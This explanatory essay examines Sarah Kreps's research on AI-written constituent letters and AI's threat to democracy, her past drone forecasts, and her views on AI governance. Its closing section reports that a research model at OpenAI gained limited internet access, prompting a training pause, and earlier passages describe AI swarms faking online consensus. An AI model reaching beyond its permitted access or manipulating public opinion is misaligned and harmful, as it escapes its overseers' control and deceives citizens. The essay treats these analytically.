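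One GPT-3 letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the legislator wrote back agreeing about the Second Amendment, but expressed confusion about the name and asked for a meeting. Another legislator warmly thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion. When Kreps and Kriner later revealed the experiment to some of the legislators, several said they could spot a fake by its lack of local detail, and some represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough.

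A reply shows that a letter passed the office's initial screening. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic message, and other researchers have used reply rates in the same way to detect racial discrimination. But an assistant can send a polite answer without deciding whether the writer is real. A reply also doesn't show that the legislator changed a vote, or even counted the letter as a sign of local opinion. The lack of a reply is just as hard to interpret, since more than four in five letters written by people got no answer either.

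Another limit of the comparison is that students wrote the human letters, so legislators received two kinds of imitation constituent mail. A real voter who mentioned the closure of a particular school might have done better than both. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 could write a generic advocacy letter nearly as well as a politically active student, which was good enough for a fake letter-writing campaign.

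### The argument of "How AI Threatens Democracy"

Kreps and Kriner built on this result in "How AI Threatens Democracy", a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*. They argued that AI-written text threatens representation, accountability and trust.

The argument about representation starts from the premise that elected officials must know what citizens want in order to respond to it. Officials can learn what people think from polls, but letters also show who cares enough to write. A language model can produce any number of letters, each different, at almost no cost. If officials cannot tell these from real ones, they can no longer use the volume of mail to judge what matters to their voters.

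The same applies to public comments on proposed regulations. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received millions of fake comments while it was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model would remove that clue by wording each one differently.

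This is the best-supported part of the argument, although letters had been losing their value as a signal for years. Kreps told Blackwood that the move from letters to emails was arguably a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions would adapt again. Legislators can hold more town meetings or pay for polls, but both cost more than reading the mail, and town meetings mainly attract people who have a free evening.

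Kreps and Kriner's argument about accountability starts from the premise that voters can reward or punish officials only if they know what the officials have done. They noted that the Russian posts of 2016 contained mistakes a native speaker would not make. Language models correct the English and can tailor a falsehood to each audience, so voters might judge officials on a partly invented record. This would require the falsehoods to persuade people. Kreps's own experiment had found that they didn't, and the article concedes that minds are hard to change.

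AI-written text could damage trust even if it persuades no one. If people know that anything they read might be fake, they may give up on telling true from false and fall back on party loyalty. Kreps told the US president's council of science advisers that the danger was that people "might just not believe anything", Democracy Digest's *Generative AI holds promise, peril for democracies* reports. This may be the most serious of the three threats, but it has the least evidence. None of these experiments followed people's trust over time, and Americans' trust in government had been falling for decades before language models could have contributed.

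For *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (2023), Kreps, George and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022 about AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Support for using the technology exceeded trust in it by about five points on a 100-point scale, and by slightly more for police surveillance. The researchers called this gap a "trust paradox", but it was just as large when the technology was described as fully under human control, so it may reflect how people answer questions about "support" and "trust" in general.

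### What newer models changed

The models in these experiments are long obsolete, so the results are best read as a record of what was possible in 2019 and 2020. Later research has changed what is known about both detection and persuasion.

Some people are very good at detecting AI-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article, while people with little experience did hardly better than chance. That fits Kreps's advice that legislators' staff should learn what to look for. It is less reassuring about the public, because newspaper readers don't have five experts to consult.

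Software that detects machine-written text needs to be more accurate than it may seem. In 2019 OpenAI put the accuracy of detectors in the low to mid 90s and thought a working system might need 99.9%. If an office gets 1,000 emails, 50 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds, it will flag about 48 machine-written emails and about 48 from real constituents. Deleting everything flagged would therefore discard about as many real emails as machine-written ones.

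Kreps's finding that AI text barely moves opinion has not held up as a general rule. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although nearly all of those readers believed the label. Most people have thought less about student athletes' pay than about immigration, which probably explains much of the contrast with Kreps's result. The messages were also written to argue for a position, whereas Kreps's GPT-2 texts imitated news.

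In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of typical campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points.

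These are large effects for politics, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A campaign would first have to get voters to do the same, and those it most wants to reach may be the least willing. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues described how networks of AI-run accounts could avoid this problem by joining online communities and creating the appearance of a consensus. This is a forecast rather than a measured effect, and it is close to what Kreps and Kriner feared would happen to legislators' inboxes.

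*AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) argues that with the 2024 elections over, attention should move to slower dangers: AI replacing political communication, wealth and power becoming more concentrated, and trustworthy news sources losing the money they need to survive. The first would make Kreps and Kriner's problem harder to solve, because a detector meant to separate machines from people is not much use when a real constituent asks a chatbot to write the letter.

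## How her view of dangerous technology changed

In 2023 Kreps warned that AI threatened democracy, but by June 2026 she was more relaxed. She told The Progress Network that she had long been "such a doomer" about drones, nuclear weapons and AI. Then she reviewed predictions of disaster, including her own, and found that none had come true. She also wondered whether her years in military intelligence after 9/11, spent waiting for attacks that never came, had made her more optimistic.

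Drones were her main example, and they allow a fair test because she published her forecasts more than ten years ago.

### The forecasts of 2014

*The Next Drone Wars* (Kreps and Zenko, 2014) argued for international agreements on the use of armed drones. At the time, only the United States, Britain and Israel had used them. That June, the Council on Foreign Relations, where Micah Zenko was a senior fellow, published the pair's longer report, *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (Zenko and Kreps, 2014). They predicted that other governments with armed drones would face the same moral hazard as the United States. Few of these governments had bases abroad, so most strikes would fall inside their own borders or just across them. The likely places included Ukraine, Georgia, Syria, Sudan and China's western edge. Zenko and Kreps also warned that countries would shoot down drones more readily than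 piloted aircraft, which could start a spiral of retaliation.

In *The Foreign Policy Essay*, a 2014 article for the legal site Lawfare, Kreps pointed out that advanced armed drones need satellite links and ground stations that most states could not build. Even Russia, France and Italy had struggled. She concluded that this was "not a story of rampant armed drone proliferation".

Her published forecasts were milder than the ones she now remembers. She told The Progress Network that in 2013 and 2014 she wrote a lot about drones "just going around and assassinating people", and quoted Senator Dianne Feinstein, who called the drone a perfect assassination weapon. The quotation is in the Council report, but Zenko and Kreps described the assassination of a political leader as "troubling though unlikely", and said the same of an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Kreps also recalls Feinstein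 talking about civilian settings, but the senator went on to complain about all the nations that wanted to buy armed drones. Kreps may have been gloomier in conversation, since she remembers telling her dissertation adviser how worried she was that a sociopath would use a drone to kill a crowd.

### What happened next

Armed drones spread much faster than Kreps expected. Fortune (2016) counted at least ten countries that had them. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), a survey by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, counted 48 countries with large reusable models like the American Predator by March 2025. The group's later list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (November 2026), has 54 entries. A few are doubtful, since Jordan may have withdrawn its drones and Turkish forces may be flying Somalia's.

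Turkey did the most to spread armed drones. In 2014 the United States kept refusing requests for advanced drones from Turkey, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey built its own and since 2021 has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones. Pakistan and the Emirates now have Chinese and Turkish models. Zenko and Kreps had hoped that American restraint would help set a norm for other sellers. They knew that China and Israel were already exporting drones, but they did not foresee that a country refused American drones would become the biggest supplier.

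The report's forecasts about how governments would use the drones were better. Russia has used them in Ukraine and Turkey has used them in northern Syria. All sides in Sudan's civil war have used them, and the strikes there have killed many civilians. Governments have also used them against enemies at home, as the report predicted. A Nigerian strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, according to Drone Wars UK. China is the main exception. Drone Wars UK found no sign that it has carried out drone strikes in a conflict.

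The prediction about escalation was less accurate in at least one important case. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The lack of a pilot may have made Iran more willing to shoot, but it also made it easier for Trump to cancel the strike.

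By 2016 Kreps had taken a middle position. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that drones would rarely win wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. This was largely true of big drones in Ukraine. The country's Turkish-made Bayraktars hit advancing Russian troops in the first months of the 2022 invasion but were rarely seen by the end of that summer. But cheap drones took over much of the fighting. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output in 2025 at 4.5 million small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In late November 2026 Russia said it had downed more than 1,000 drones, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

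Armed groups use drones too. ACLED, which records political violence, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa. But such attacks are spreading. ACLED recorded one in Colombia in 2023 and 149 in 2025, some of them far from the usual conflict zones, according to the Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

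### Have drones become assassination weapons?

Kreps said she could not think of a case in which anyone had used a drone to assassinate people in a civilian setting, but there have been several attempts. In August 2018 attackers sent drones carrying explosives at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (The Washington Post, *With drone attacks, the era of joystick terrorism appears to have arrived*). In November 2021 a drone exploded outside the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister and injured seven of his guards (Dzikansky, 2021, *1 Drone Assassination Attempt Against Iraqi Prime Minister, 2 Key Lessons*). Heuer (2024) reported that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had aimed three drones at the Israeli prime minister's house while he was away (*Hezbollah drones target Netanyahu's home; PM calls it 'assassination' attempt*).

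All three leaders survived, but other targets did not. TRT World reported that the Houthis, who were fighting Yemen's government, killed its intelligence chief with a drone in January 2019. In 2026 Congolese forces killed the spokesman of the M23 rebels, and Morocco killed a commander of the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara. These killings are close to what Feinstein feared from governments that bought drones, but they happened in wartime, so they do not contradict Kreps's claim about civilian settings. A September 2026 case is harder to classify. Sunatimes' *Somalia* (2026) reported that a drone had struck the home of a former head of Somalia's prisons, who survived, and that the opposition accused the government of using military force in a political dispute.

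Her claim holds up best for lone killers in countries at peace. The man who shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024 flew a drone over the site beforehand, then used a rifle. Even people in the drone industry can face older dangers, such as the car explosion that seriously injured the head of a Russian drone factory in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Russian drone factory director seriously injured in car explosion*.

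That same month, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Explosive drone found at German airport used by Ukrainian aircraft* the discovery of a drone fitted with a detonator. Germany's interior minister called it a "new quality of danger". The drone harmed no one, but it shows that an armed drone can turn up in a country at peace.

Most of the harms that Zenko and Kreps thought were likely have happened. The two they called unlikely, a mass-casualty attack with chemical or biological agents and the killing of a national leader, have not. When Kreps says that none of the predictions came true, she seems to mean only the most extreme ones.

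### Two reasons why disasters might not happen

Kreps offered two main explanations for failed predictions. Warnings can mobilise resistance, which slows a technology down, and people who want to do harm often have easier ways to do it. Her adviser had made the second point in response to her worry about the sociopath. She also suggested that few people may want to commit mass murder.

Drones are only weak evidence for the first explanation. The main restraint on their export was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement under which members were to refuse almost all sales of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Kreps now says this worked fairly well but pushed manufacturers towards smaller drones below the limit. She had predicted in 2014 that lighter technology would eventually put armed drones under the payload threshold. The Bayraktar, which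 carries about 150 kilograms, is one such drone. So the agreement changed which drones countries bought more than it reduced the number of countries that had them. One-way attack drones are also becoming more like short-range missiles, which makes them harder to regulate, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments.

The second explanation was stronger in 2014 than it is now. It depends on how the cost and difficulty of a drone attack compare with those of a gun or a car bomb, and drones have become far cheaper and easier to fly. Kreps told The Progress Network that the newer Iranian attack drones are recognisable descendants of what the United States flew in the early 2000s, and that the big change was putting weapons on the Predator. She may be right about the engineering, but many armed groups can use drones today because they no longer need the millions of dollars and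 trained crew that a Predator required.

If attackers have easier means, some warnings were mistaken and people can worry less, but if warnings prevented the disasters, a good safety record is a reason to keep warning. For example, programmers spent years before 2000 correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, partly because of the repairs, but many people thought the warnings looked foolish.

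Kreps mentioned the man who coined the phrase "cyber 9/11" and later regretted sensationalising the threat. She could not say whether the alarm had prevented such an attack or whether it was never likely. To find out, a researcher would have to trace particular cases, asking what would have led to the disaster and whether a warning had led anyone to block it.

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the next technology is safe. Suppose that ten technologies had each raised fears of catastrophe and none had caused one. By the usual 95% standard, that record would still be compatible with a risk as high as about 26% for the next technology, assuming it was similar to the first ten. The record would also be subject to a selection effect, because people can only look back on it if no catastrophe has wiped them out.

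Kreps said that people can estimate probabilities when they face "risk", but not when they face the "uncertainty" of new technologies. This distinction is a reason not to read too much into the past. She used it to criticise executives who predict when disaster will come, but it applies equally to optimists, who cannot work out that the odds of a catastrophe are low.

### The cycle in *Harnessing Disruption*

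Her forthcoming book, *Harnessing Disruption*, develops this change of view into a general theory. Oxford University Press has scheduled the hardback for 5 January 2027. An audio publisher had listed the audiobook for 2 June 2026, but someone interviewing Kreps that month still called the book forthcoming.

The publisher's description outlines a five-stage cycle: a technology emerges, people give early warnings, a crisis hits, governments put the problem on their agenda, and institutions respond. In her abstract, Kreps cites nuclear arms control as a successful response and social media as a case where responses came too late or failed. She argues that people who know which stage they are in can act before the damage is irreversible.

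Nuclear weapons fit the stages fairly well. Some of the scientists who built the bomb warned of an arms race before the United States used it in 1945. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, the treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 20 countries would have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today. Zenko and Kreps used the same comparison in 2014 to argue that drones were controllable, so she already believed in institutions when she was, by her own account, a doomer.

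But the nuclear success was partly due to luck. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The institutions have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

If institutions respond only after a crisis, as the cycle describes, people have to survive the crisis to learn from it. Societies can usually survive the failures of social media or cryptocurrency, but they might not survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The cycle is therefore most reassuring about technologies whose failures are limited.

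The pattern is also hard to test, because one that ends in either success or failure fits almost any history unless it predicts which will follow. Kreps offered some possible predictors in the interview. She suggested that armies gave up chemical weapons partly because they were of little use. In 1915 the gas blew back onto the soldiers who had released it. Countries kept nuclear weapons because they deter enemies even when nobody uses them, but their destructive power also gave governments a strong reason to limit them.

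### Why she thinks AI is hard to govern

By these standards AI is a poor candidate for arms control. Kreps called AI governance "close to impossible", mainly because no government or company can be sure that its rivals are complying. If the others may be building a system in secret, each has a reason to build it too. She does not think AI's harms are severe enough to deter people from using it, as the destructive power of nuclear weapons does. She also said that a moratorium is in nobody's economic interest, recalling that Elon Musk had called for a pause and then, when nobody followed, decided to speed up his own AI development.

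The breadth of AI is another obstacle. Kreps described a meeting at a large technology company where 30 experts named 30 different problems as the most important, from deepfakes to unemployment. She concluded that separate groups should take on separate problems.

She also thinks that predicting doom by a certain date makes governance harder, because people stop listening when the date passes. Her example was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who she said had forecast "the end of days" for 2025 and then moved it to 2027. This overstates his warning. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks, which could be true even if no attack took place. But Kreps is right that a movement can lose allies when a date it predicted passes without disaster. This also qualifies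 her first explanation, because warnings mobilise people only while they remain credible.

She also doubted that AI was still improving at its fastest rate, and thought AI agents mattered less than the arrival of ChatGPT had. Those views have held up poorly over the past six months, during which AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic began supplying its Claude models for military use in 2024 through the defence software company Palantir. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The refusal surprised Kreps, who wondered what the company had thought it was getting into. She said that firms uncomfortable with military uses should stay out from the start. She compared Anthropic's staff to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom opposed dropping the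 atomic bomb on Japan and found that the decision was no longer theirs.

Anthropic replied that it supported most military and intelligence work but objected to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said the company's contracts had never covered either use. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. Anthropic's concern was that some lawful uses would still be wrong or dangerous, whereas Kreps described the dispute as a worry about whether the Pentagon would act lawfully.

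Her more practical objection is that refusing work achieves little when a competitor will take it, as OpenAI did. She thought that in 2018 Google had been able to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, because no other company was ready to replace Google. But Maven continued without Google, so refusing had the same weakness then. Refusing can still make the disagreement public, which gives legislators and voters a chance to take it up.

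### Pauses and the case for institutions

Kreps's pessimism about governing AI seems to conflict with a book that, according to its publisher, argues that technologies can be governed. The two are compatible if she means that a worldwide limit on AI is unachievable but narrower rules on deepfakes or bias are possible. Those narrower rules would not cover the dangers that worry Amodei most, where one careless developer could harm everyone and a rule that covers only some developers may not be enough.

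To guide policy, Kreps's theory would also have to help a government in the middle of the cycle judge whether it is too early or too late to act. The book's abstract attributes the failure over social media partly to late responses, while in the interview Kreps said that the European Union's AI Act had come too early and that Europe had fallen far behind. The Act took effect only in August 2024, when American companies already had a long lead, so it cannot explain much of the gap. She also cited a statistic that AI accounted for 90% of American economic growth. This probably comes from an estimate for early 2025 that counted spending on computers and software, which measures how much companies invested rather than what AI produced.

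OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small test of her view of moratoria. Axios reported in August that the company was halting some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company restarted training without a live internet connection.

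These pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work for safety reasons even when its rivals haven't agreed to do the same. They also fit the cycle on a small scale, since a scare led to new rules. But they are weak evidence against Kreps's claim about moratoria. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a fault in its containment, and a two-week break does a company far less harm than giving up a lead. A long moratorium would also require each company to trust that the others had stopped, which OpenAI didn't need in order to pause.
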